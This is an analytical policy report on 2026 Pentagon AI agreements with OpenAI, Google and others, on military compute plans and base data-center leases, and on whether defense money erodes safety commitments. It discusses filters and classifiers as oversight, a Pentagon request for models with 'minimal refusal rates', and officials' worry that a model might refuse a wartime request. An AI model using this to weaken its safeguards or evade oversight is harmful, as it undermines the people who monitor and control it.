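OpenAI deleted the phrase without an announcement. It kept a rule against using its models to harm people or develop weapons, and said it was already helping the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with cybersecurity tools. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the defense company Anduril on countering drones, and in June 2025 it signed its $200 million prototype agreement with the Pentagon.

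By early 2026 OpenAI was also on a team in the drone-swarm contest that Google left. Its models would turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, which OpenAI said complied with its policies. The company's policy two years earlier would have ruled out the project, even if a team could plausibly argue that translating an order is different from choosing a target.

### The agreement of February 27

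OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on the day Hegseth announced he was excluding Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly backed Anthropic hours before, according to Fortune (2026). After several days of criticism, he admitted that OpenAI shouldn't have rushed and that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

The company set out its defense in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It has three "red lines":

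- no mass surveillance within the United States;
- no directing of autonomous weapons;
- no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract. They begin by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", so the strength of each red line depends on how the contract limits that permission.

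#### Autonomous weapons

The contract bars the Pentagon from letting the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. The reference to the department's policy matters most, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". An officer might, for example, launch a swarm of drones with orders to attack any armored vehicle inside a ten-kilometer square for the next hour, with no person approving the individual strikes. Once senior officials have cleared the swarm, the clause doesn't obviously forbid OpenAI's model from directing it, whereas Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have.

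OpenAI replies that its models run only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Today's large models are too big and slow to run on a drone, as a Google researcher told Fortune. A cloud system can also be cut off if something goes wrong. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) points out that cloud networks could also run automated decision-making systems. A model in a data center could pick the targets and send a list to drones that fly and aim with simpler software.

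In July 2026 OpenAI published a fuller set of principles for its national security work, which bring its position closer to the Pentagon's. They require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but OpenAI explains that a person doesn't have to decide on every action. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration, as the officer with the swarm has done. OpenAI does not rule out work on targeting, though it promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of it. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) presents the February red lines as consistent with these principles. The swarm example, however, suggests that the July version allows more than a plain reading of "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" would.

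#### Surveillance

The original surveillance clause covered only Americans' "private information", which left out the kind of data that had worried Amodei, such as location records, browsing histories and other data that anyone can buy from brokers. When a user on X asked whether the Pentagon could analyze such data in bulk, OpenAI's head of national security, Katrina Mulligan, answered that it had no legal authority to. This was wrong, as the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without warrants, and the Pentagon told Congress that its lawyers had approved.

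Public pressure after the signing led OpenAI and the Pentagon to improve their agreement with new wording on March 2. Under that wording, the system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including "deliberate" tracking with purchased data. OpenAI said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

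Critics object to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". An analyst might ask the model to map everyone in contact with a foreign suspect and receive details on 300 Americans. Because the analyst didn't set out to monitor Americans, the clause may not apply, even though the Pentagon would now have their profiles. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, told The Intercept (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026) that the Pentagon might not even count compiling files on citizens from databases as "surveillance". Carson isn't neutral, since he helped found a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an analysis by a scholar of government procurement, independently concludes that the word "intentionally" could nullify the ban if surveillance isn't defined.

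#### Whose law, and as of when

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon refers to existing laws and Pentagon directives instead of stating its own prohibitions. OpenAI argues that it refers to them as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the contract. The published excerpts support this only in part. They cite the autonomous weapons directive with its date, January 25, 2023, but the clause on human control refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies without asking Congress. An unpublished part of the contract may specify which version of the rules applies.

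Tillipman sees a deeper problem in who interprets the law. During an operation, the government decides whether a use is lawful, and a supplier that disagrees can only complain afterward. Her objection is stronger for OpenAI's contract, which is an "other transaction" agreement, because the law that governs disputes over ordinary federal contracts does not cover such agreements. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but by then the forbidden use would already have happened.

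#### The safety layer and the engineers

OpenAI's best defense is that it runs the "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software around its models, and can update it during the contract. A classifier, a small program that labels each request, could block an attempt to build files on a million Americans before the model answers. Anthropic had no such means of enforcing its ban, so OpenAI can fairly argue that its restrictions are better enforced, even though they are more weakly worded.

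How long OpenAI can use that power is uncertain. Tillipman asks whether OpenAI's control of the filters or the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful request. Hegseth's January strategy favors models without such constraints. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

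The contract also places OpenAI engineers inside the military. Documents that The Intercept obtained allow them to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations. OpenAI counts these engineers as a safeguard, along with cleared safety researchers who stay involved. The engineers can see things that a remote supplier would miss, but their main task is to help the military install and use the system, which puts them in a poor position to object to how a commander uses it.

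The February 27 amendment has a section headed "System Oversight" that might answer some of these questions, but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it has received on Google and xAI. Its absence is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their classified agreements.

### The papers on refusals

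During The Intercept's lawsuit, the government released a version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" that are designed for national security and have "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) also reports that OpenAI and the government signed a document on February 6 agreeing to a version with that label.

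OpenAI says that the released text was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said that it was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

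There is reason to believe OpenAI's denial, because it is specific and the signed contract would disprove it if it were false. But the denial covers only one phrase. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, about testing and refining Mission Models, and the government blacked out its entire text. The documents show that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, but they don't show what the two sides agreed on instead.

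A model can refuse fewer requests without having fewer safeguards against abuse. An army doctor who asks how to treat nerve gas poisoning needs an answer that a public chatbot might withhold. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". The draft doesn't specify which requests the model should stop refusing, so it would have allowed either reading.

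### What Anthropic had asked for

Anthropic wanted its two bans written as plain prohibitions. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon offered to use some of Anthropic's wording in the last week of talks, but Anthropic thought the terms would let the department ignore the limits when it chose. The table compares what the three companies sought or accepted.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement, as amended | Google's agreement |
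|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned | No "intentional" domestic surveillance | "Should not" happen without human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare banned | Banned where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not" happen without human oversight |
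| Safety filters | No way to see or block individual uses | OpenAI controls them | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

Google's terms are the loosest in every row of the table except the last, where Anthropic had no technical control. Altman had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every company. He may have hoped to set a minimum, but Google's agreement two months later was looser than those terms.

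### The agreements of May 1, 2026

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection to use AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In the announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and promises a system that avoids dependence on any one supplier. It also reports that more than 1.3 million people had used its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months.

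It contains no contract terms. In a letter of July 6, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth for the full texts of the agreements (Warren 2026). She asked whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms, whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies limits that it had refused Anthropic. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. The letter cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to give up its reservations.

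Having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon from the dependence it had on Claude, but it also weakens each company's ability to set limits, because the department can turn to another supplier if one refuses a use. Companies with stricter terms risk losing work to more permissive competitors unless Congress or the Pentagon sets the same rules for all.

### Why the two companies changed course

Defense revenue does little to explain why the companies dropped their bans. OpenAI dropped its ban 17 months before its first large Pentagon agreement, and Google dropped its pledge five months before signing its own $200 million agreement for AI prototypes. On the day OpenAI signed an agreement covering classified networks, it announced raising $110 billion from investors, 550 times the ceiling of its earlier Pentagon agreement. Investors and commercial customers paid for both companies' data centers.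 Hope of future defense sales explains the changes better than financial need, since a company may loosen its rules to win a customer it doesn't yet have.

Both companies also cite rivals abroad. OpenAI argues that adversaries are building AI into their armed forces and that the American military needs strong models. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's progress in AI made this argument much more persuasive in 2025 than in 2018. It is a good reason to work for the Pentagon, but a weaker one for giving up particular limits. Turner's proposed limits, for example, would still have allowed missile defense, logistics and most intelligence analysis.

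Competition fits the timing better. When Google left Maven in 2018, it gave up a small contract in a field it cared little about. By 2026 it was competing with OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic for the same customers, and its leaders could tell their staff that nearly every rival had accepted the same terms. Altman's remark about xAI shows that he expected competitors to undercut any limits OpenAI kept.

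The change of government matters most for the agreements of 2026. It can't explain why OpenAI dropped its ban in January 2024, under President Biden. Google announced its new principles 15 days after President Trump took office, which suggests a connection, although a company of its size probably began such a revision earlier. In January 2026, however, Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, and in February his threat against Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that refused. Turner had warned Google's lawyers that if the threat stood, the government could do the same to Google. Google was also fighting the Justice Department over antitrust, which gave it another reason to avoid a quarrel. OpenAI, by contrast, was already expanding its Pentagon work three weeks before Anthropic's deadline, as the paper it signed on February 6 shows.

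Changed convictions are the hardest explanation to test. OpenAI attributes its new approach to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats, and argues that elected governments should decide how to use force. Its leaders may well believe this. But their beliefs and their commercial interests both favored the new approach, so the outcome doesn't show which of them led to it. Anthropic's beliefs and commercial interests conflicted, at least over its last two restrictions. Google employees' convictions seem to have changed less than their power to act on them.

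Google's pledge was easy to delete, and either company could easily restore its old policy, but enforcing it would be harder. Google left the Pentagon's AI program in 2018 with almost no consequences, but the Pentagon has since punished another supplier for a smaller refusal. A Google researcher told Fortune that agreements like Google's also set a precedent that will make it harder to tighten terms for more capable systems.

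A law would avoid this problem because it would bind every supplier. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, and Google says it agrees that AI should not carry out mass surveillance or run autonomous weapons without human control. But when Google signed its Pentagon deal in April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Congress was far from passing any such limits.

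## Pentagon computing plans and data centers on military bases

Defense contracts have paid for very little of the computing capacity that AI companies use today. Investors, lenders and commercial customers supplied nearly all the money for it at SpaceX, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two steps the Pentagon took in 2026 could change this. It asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars to buy its own AI supercomputers, and the Army began leasing land on its bases to companies that build data centers.

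### The AI Arsenal request

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027, the year that began in October 2026, includes $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal initiative". The department now buys graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, in scattered clusters. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the department wants to build a planned set of sites instead. Contractors would build data centers hardened against attack and approved for the most sensitive intelligence work, and install the first GPUs and supercomputers in them as part of the same program. The government would own both the data centers and the hardware.

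A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the initiative would "maximize federal buying power" and that the new sites would support AI across the federal government as well as in the armed forces.

Most of the money would go to chipmakers and builders. An AI developer such as OpenAI would benefit only if the Pentagon also bought its models to run on the new machines. The developers' position could even weaken if the Pentagon owned the machines. OpenAI's best safeguard in its Pentagon agreement is that it runs the filters around its models in the cloud. The Pentagon could instead run openly published models on its own supercomputers, and no supplier could then refuse anything.

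### One-time money

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request includes $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding, which Congress votes on every year, and $350 billion in mandatory funding, which Congress would approve once, in a reconciliation bill. AI Arsenal draws on the mandatory funding, but DefenseScoop doesn't report the proportion, so annual funding may cover some of the initiative's $29.5 billion. The initiative's mandatory funds would also set up a National Security Investment Fund for factories, energy systems, communications networks and logistics, so some of the money may not buy computers.

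The same budget requests $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", meaning computing that the government owns and controls outright. All of the money depends on the reconciliation bill, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. The budget line had no funding in fiscal 2025 or 2026, and the budget doesn't itemize the request or name the agency that would run the infrastructure.

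The $4.2 billion request may be part of the $29.5 billion request. Both are for government-owned computers for secret work, in the same year and from the same kind of money. The $4.2 billion appears in the Pentagon's list of equipment purchases, which would show only part of a program that also covers buildings and an investment fund. But $4.2 billion seems low for the computers in a $29.5 billion program. The Pentagon is therefore asking for either $29.5 billion or $33.7 billion in total, and the difference is too small to affect the comparisons with commercial spending below.

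One-time funding suits buildings better than computers, which need replacing sooner. If half of the $29.5 billion went to chips and the Pentagon replaced them every five years, the replacements would cost about $3 billion a year, roughly what all federal agencies combined have recently committed to AI contracts each year. Congress would have to fund the replacements, electricity and staff through the annual budget.

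### The response in Congress

While senior Republicans resisted the reconciliation bill, the White House sent Congress an emergency request in June for $87.6 billion, prompted largely by the war with Iran. The request did not replace the AI plans. Lackey points out that its closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what the money would buy.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated November 15, six weeks after the fiscal year began. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee criticized the Pentagon for relying on one-time money. It wrote that the department had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed the bill, and that when Congress misses its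 deadline and extends the previous year's funding, programs that rely on reconciliation get no extension.

The committee responded by moving almost $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the annual budget, prioritizing missiles and aircraft. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion for the F-35. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else, less than half the cost of AI Arsenal, so the committee can't have moved the whole initiative into the annual budget.

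Congress also passes a defense authorization act each year, which sets policy and approves programs but doesn't fund them. The latest text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. Its titles on procurement and research have no section devoted to AI Arsenal or sovereign AI infrastructure. The omission isn't a rejection, because the act sets amounts for individual programs in separate tables, but it suggests that lawmakers aren't interested in writing rules about either plan. One section of the research title covers the availability of annual reports from the Pentagon's independent test office, which removed its public reports from its website this year.

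### Amazon's plan for government customers

Amazon's plans are further along than the Pentagon's. In November 2025 it announced it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers and start building in 2026. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts to the parts of its cloud reserved for government work, including those for Secret and Top Secret data. Companies usually measure a data center's size by the electric power it can draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

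At Amazon's prices, a gigawatt of government AI computing costs about $38 billion, so AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion would buy roughly three-quarters of a gigawatt.

Amazon plans to spend almost 13 times as much as the Pentagon has so far ordered from all four companies on its joint cloud contract, so Amazon is building for the demand it expects from civilian agencies as well as the military. IBM did something similar when it developed its 701 computer with only a few promised sales, though Amazon's investment is far larger.

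This is the best evidence that government demand leads companies to build compute. Commercial customers can't rent space in a Top Secret cloud, so Amazon would not build one without the government. But it might have built the same capacity for commercial customers, who, like Anthropic, have been renting whatever computing they can find. If chips and power are scarce, a government order may change who gets a data center without increasing total capacity.

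### How the base leases work

The Army's plan requires almost no public money. A Bloomberg report, *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026), appeared on March 26, when the Army named the first developers. The arrangement works as follows:

1. President Trump ordered the military in July 2025 to identify suitable sites on its bases and lease them to data center developers through competitions.
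2. In February 2026 the Army invited proposals for leases of 50 years, as DefenseScoop reported, and a month later it chose two developers.
3. The Army then negotiates the terms with each developer exclusively. The Army Corps of Engineers conducts the talks and reviews the environmental effects, and the Army has to finish this review before it signs a final lease.
4. The developer pays to build and run the data center. It also bears the cost of dismantling it at the end, according to 李, in *以土地换算力*, a Chinese article that relays reporting by the Financial Times.
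5. Instead of rent, the Army takes a share of the computing capacity.
6. The developer sells the rest to commercial customers.

| | Fort Bliss, Texas | Dugway Proving Ground, Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Carlyle, a private equity firm | CyrusOne, owned by KKR and a BlackRock subsidiary |
| Land | 1,384 acres | 1,201 acres |
| Planned power | 2.5 to 3 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| First operation | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2029 |
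| Announced investment | About $2 billion | About $2 billion |

The dates come from the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, and the power figures from Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*. The deals were still conditional in March. By December the Army had leased the Fort Bliss land to Carlyle, according to In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*.

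The announced $4 billion can't be the full cost of sites of 3.5 to 4 gigawatts, which would cost about $135 billion to $155 billion at Amazon's $38 billion per gigawatt. The $4 billion probably covers a first stage, or land preparation and buildings without most of the chips. The difference could also mean that the developers will build far less than 4 gigawatts.

The Army's gain depends on the size of its share, which it has not published. A spokesperson told Truthout that the Army would receive "a key portion" of the computing capacity, worth at least as much as the cash rent would have been (in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*). Land is a small part of the cost of a data center, so this minimum may be very low. If the Fort Bliss site rented for $10,000 an acre, the rent would be about $14 million a year. At the price Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing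 capacity, that would pay for about eight hours of Anthropic's use each year.

The developers have reason to offer much more, since they also get a guarded site where local governments have little say. But Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, worries that the Army will settle for too little, which would make the leases "a huge public subsidy". The Army answers that the developers take all the financial risk and that it gets computing it would otherwise have to buy. This would be convincing if the Army published the share, but until it does, nobody outside the negotiations can compare what each side is getting.

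### Power, water and foreign parts

The 3-gigawatt Fort Bliss data center would use more electricity than all 460,000 customers of El Paso Electric, the local utility, combined. Carlyle plans to generate power on the site and reuse its water in a closed system. MeriTalk reported that the leases permit both so that the developers don't strain public systems.

A month after the Army chose Carlyle, the local utilities knew little about the Fort Bliss data center. El Paso's water company told the Texas Tribune (2026) that it had only just joined the discussions. El Paso Electric had received no formal request for service and did not know whether the site would connect to its grid. In May, Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to the Army secretary about the project's location, environmental effects, infrastructure demands and security (Escobar, 2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter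 to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*). By July more lawmakers were questioning the leases, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), citing Politico. *Pentagon's Military Base Data Center Plans Draw Congressional Scrutiny* (Prior, 2026) gives energy and water use as their main concerns.

Their objections have had limited effect on legislation. In early June the House Armed Services Committee rejected data center amendments to the authorization act (Picon and Davidson (2026), in *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). Later that month the House Appropriations Committee added language to its defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases, and approved the bill 34 to 27 (Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

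In July the House passed an authorization bill with a security rule from Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, that would stop companies on leased military land from using certain circuit boards, advanced chips and other parts based on where they are made. The Army objected that the rule could jeopardize more than $1.3 billion of private investment, according to *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans*, a Newsmax story reposted by BenLurkin (2026). The Army may have been right that developers can't easily find alternatives, but it was opposing a security rule to keep private investment, when a military buyer might have been expected to insist on secure hardware. The rule takes effect only if the final act includes it.

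The Army has since tightened its terms. In November it offered land at nine more bases, in nine states, with proposals due by January 18, 2027. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that these leases would run for 25 years, with a possible extension. The Army will consider a power plant on its own, but any data center must come with a power plant. Each site must be able to restore power within an hour if the grid fails and keep it on for at least 14 days. Developers should avoid drawing on aquifers and prefer sources such as reused industrial water. These terms address the two most common complaints in El Paso, although a gas-fired plant still affects neighbors' air.

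According to the Chinese article's list, the Air Force has also looked for developers for projects at eight of its bases. Together with the Army's 11, that makes 19 installations, but most of the projects are still at the bidding stage.

### Defense money and commercial money compared

The sums in these plans are hard to compare because they cover different periods, and some are requests or promises while others are money already spent. At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year. Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Anthropic's figures come from its stock market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

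| | Period | Status | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI contracts, all federal agencies | Yearly average, September 2023 to March 2026 | Committed | 2.9 |
| AI Arsenal | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | 29.5 |
| Amazon's government plan | Several years | Announced, upper limit | 50 |
| Two Army base projects | To fiscal 2029 | Announced, private money | 4 |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet and Meta | 2026 | Forecast | 490–520 |
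| SpaceX's capital spending on AI | July to September 2026 | Spent | 16.4 |
| Anthropic's computing costs | January to June 2026 | Spent | 12.1 |
| Anthropic's cloud commitments | Several years | Promised under contract | At least 475 |

Only the federal AI contracts are money the government has committed. They equal about 0.6 percent of what the three large companies planned to spend in 2026. Even if the Pentagon's cloud orders, which average about $1 billion a year, were all for AI and none were already counted, the share would be below 1 percent.

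Amazon's government plan raises the estimate. If Amazon spends the full $50 billion evenly over five years, that is $10 billion a year, or 5 percent of its capital spending and 2 percent of the three companies' total. Adding the federal contracts brings the government's share to about 2.5 percent. This estimate is high because some of the contracts pay for Amazon's services and are therefore counted twice, and because Amazon's customers include civilian agencies.

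AI Arsenal would make a noticeable difference if Congress funded it. The full $29.5 billion, if spent in one year, would equal about 6 percent of the three companies' forecast for 2026. If the Pentagon committed the money as quickly as it did its last reconciliation funds, the first year's share would be closer to 3 percent.

Anthropic spent about $12.1 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research and development. At that rate it would spend about $24 billion in a full year. The Pentagon's $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal is a larger sum, but it would buy machines that last for years, while Anthropic's $12.1 billion covers six months of use. If the Pentagon's machines lasted five years, they would cost $5.9 billion a year, about a quarter of Anthropic's yearly spending.

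Anthropic has promised at least $475 billion to cloud companies over the coming years, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Over the same number of years, AI Arsenal would come to about 6 percent of the smaller sum and 4 percent of the larger. The Pentagon has shut Anthropic out, and military revenue did not support these commitments. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay based on usage.

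Defense money accounts for perhaps 1 percent of the present buildout, or 2 to 3 percent if Amazon's plan is included. The prediction that defense revenue pays for compute fails here mainly because these amounts are too small.

### Land, permits, power and loans

The government can also help data centers without paying for them, and a small contribution could matter a great deal if it removed the main obstacle.

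For data center developers, permission to build is a bigger obstacle than land. Even at $50,000 an acre, the whole Fort Bliss site would cost about $69 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a gigawatt of computing. In the 2026 midterm elections, voters passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to In These Times, and an August poll by the University of Pennsylvania found that about three in five adults opposed new data centers in their area. Local governments have little control over federal land, so a base is attractive to a developer that a county might turn away. Federal environmental law still applies, however, and a lawsuit over the environmental review could take up the time the developer had saved.

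Bases offer less help with electricity, because developers have to bring or build their own supply, as they would elsewhere. But a base may make a power plant easier to approve. Slocum argues that officials could now describe any plant on a grid that serves a base as necessary for national security, and so protect fossil fuel plants that would otherwise close. No court or regulator has yet tested this prediction.

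Developers carry the whole financial risk of the base projects, which have not used federal loans. The Pentagon does lend elsewhere, such as a $620 million loan to a rare earth minerals company, which Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee tried and failed to have investigated. The investment fund in the AI Arsenal request could put money into energy systems, which might include power for data centers, but the fund doesn't exist yet.

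Companies may invest because they expect a buyer, as they did when missile and space programs bought the first microchips. Amazon's plan partly fits this pattern. Under the Army's leases, by contrast, the Army pays nothing and receives part of the output. Lenders assessing whether Carlyle can repay its debts will look at the commercial customers for the rest of the output.

Together these routes probably affect where companies build more than how much they build. Carlyle and CyrusOne invest in data centers all over the country and would presumably have put the money into other sites if the Army had not offered any. The strongest argument that the bases add capacity is that opposition elsewhere has become strong enough to stop projects altogether. If that continues, federal land could become one of the few places where developers can build on this scale.

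### The military's reliance on commercial data centers

The armed forces also depend on computing capacity and its suppliers. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who heads the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, argued in a newspaper column in May that a shortage of computing capacity could be "catastrophic" for the armed forces because modern weapons need enormous amounts of data. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) summarizes the column and reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled being alarmed that a supplier's software might fail or refuse a request during the next war.

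Most of the evidence supports this reverse claim. The most capable models run in data centers that companies built for other customers, and the Pentagon pays only a small part of the cost. It was able to move most of its AI work off Claude in about three and a half months only because competing companies had already built models and the computers to run them. By contrast, the government bought nearly everything the early microchip industry made.

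Relying on commercial data centers is a military risk because they are much easier to hit than a bunker. Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Middle East at the start of the 2026 war, which Deptula takes as proof that such buildings are part of national power. AI Arsenal's hardened sites are a reasonable response to that danger. They might also improve safety in a narrower sense, because a building approved for top-level intelligence protects a model's weights against theft better than an ordinary commercial center does.

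Government-owned computers would solve only part of the problem Michael described. They would let the Pentagon stop a supplier from switching off a service, but a model might still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. To remove that risk too, the Pentagon would have to train its own models or alter those of other companies. The budget request describes computers but not the researchers who would do this work.

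### What would be hard to undo

The budget requests are the easiest part to reverse, because Congress can decline to fund them. A finished AI Arsenal would be harder to abandon. Once intelligence offices had moved their secret data to the new sites, returning it to a commercial cloud would require new security approvals and new connections for every system. But the Pentagon would be less tied to any one AI company, because it could change the models on its machines at any time.

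The leases are the longest commitments in any of these plans. A 50-year lease signed in 2026 runs until 2076, so if chips last about five years, a data center on that land will go through ten sets of them under terms the Army negotiated for the first. Giving the Army a percentage of capacity is a sensible way to deal with this, provided that the developer keeps replacing the machines. The published terms don't show what happens if it stops replacing them.

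The Army leases the land under section 2667 of Title 10, which normally limits leases to five years and lets the military revoke them at any time. Officials may waive either rule if they decide that doing so would promote national defense or the public interest. A 50-year lease requires them to waive the five-year limit. Lenders will press them to waive the revocation rule too, because few would finance billions of dollars of construction on land that the Army could take back at any time.

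In the nine newer projects, the Army could come to depend on the developer. New Pentagon rules require most bases to be able to run for at least three months without outside supplies. If a private plant supplies a base's emergency power, the Army can't easily end the lease without finding another source, even if the neighboring data center has become useless or people nearby have good reason to want it closed. The shorter lease term of 25 years limits this problem, although a power plant can last longer than that.

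Amazon's secret capacity is also difficult to reuse, because the company can't sell spare room in a Top Secret cloud to its ordinary customers. If government demand disappoints, Amazon will be left with expensive, underused buildings. That would be a setback but wouldn't threaten the survival of a company that spends $200 billion a year.

Commercial commitments could do the most harm. Anthropic owes much of the $475 billion it has promised to cloud companies whether or not customers use its models, and many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, around 2 percent of that sum. Military orders did not create these commitments, but the commitments leave Anthropic with much less room to lose customers in a dispute with the government.

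## Does dependence on defense money weaken or strengthen safety commitments?

Some people expect defense money to weaken safety commitments, because the Pentagon can put much more of a company's revenue at risk than it pays the company. Others expect military customers to make AI companies more careful. The first argument is mainly about use restrictions and the second mostly about promises to test and secure models, so both could be right about the same company.

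### The argument that defense money weakens commitments

The argument has five premises:

1. Defense sales, or the threat of losing them and other sales with them, matter to the company.
2. The military wants fewer limits than the company has promised.
3. The company gives way.
4. The concession spreads to the company's other products and to its rivals.
5. The change is hard to reverse.

A company that makes a concession has weakened a commitment, even if it could easily reverse the concession. If other companies make the same concession and it lasts, the whole industry changes.

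Dubach's blog essay *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* compares AI companies with Lockheed Martin, which he says took about 50 years to become dependent on government contracts, and he expects AI companies to do so faster. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were losing billions of dollars a year, and defense contracts offered multi-year income that would not vanish when a competitor released a better model.

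Defense sales are a small part of AI companies' revenue, which is the obvious objection to the idea that the companies depend on them. Even Dubach puts the government's share of revenue at only 5 percent for OpenAI and 2 percent for Anthropic, and the payments on public record are much smaller. The government's lawyers cited Anthropic's growth in court as evidence that excluding it had done no real harm. But a company can lose more than its defense sales. A week before Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that the designation would amount to a secondary boycott, in which the government presses a company's customers to stop dealing with it. Eight of the ten biggest American companies reportedly used Anthropic's products. Defense money therefore matters much less to these companies than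 the threats a defense customer can make.

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is the best evidence that the military wants fewer limits. Besides requiring "any lawful use" terms, it states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Tillipman quotes it. (Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.)

According to a commentary in Lawfare, the disputed limits may not have blocked anything the military wanted to do. Amodei objected to running fully autonomous weapons on current models, but he was willing to help with research on such weapons. The military doesn't use them without a person involved, and they might not pass its legal reviews. This argument is persuasive about weapons in early 2026, but less so about surveillance, since a defense agency had already bought Americans' location data without warrants. A limit that blocks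 nothing today can also block something in two years, so the Pentagon had a reason to remove it and Anthropic had a reason to keep it.

### When a company gives way

Rozenshtein answers the fear that companies will give way by arguing that a company can keep its limits and lose the government's business, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* similarly treats the dispute as an ordinary disagreement between a buyer and a seller. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a supplier can also legitimately negotiate limits on use.

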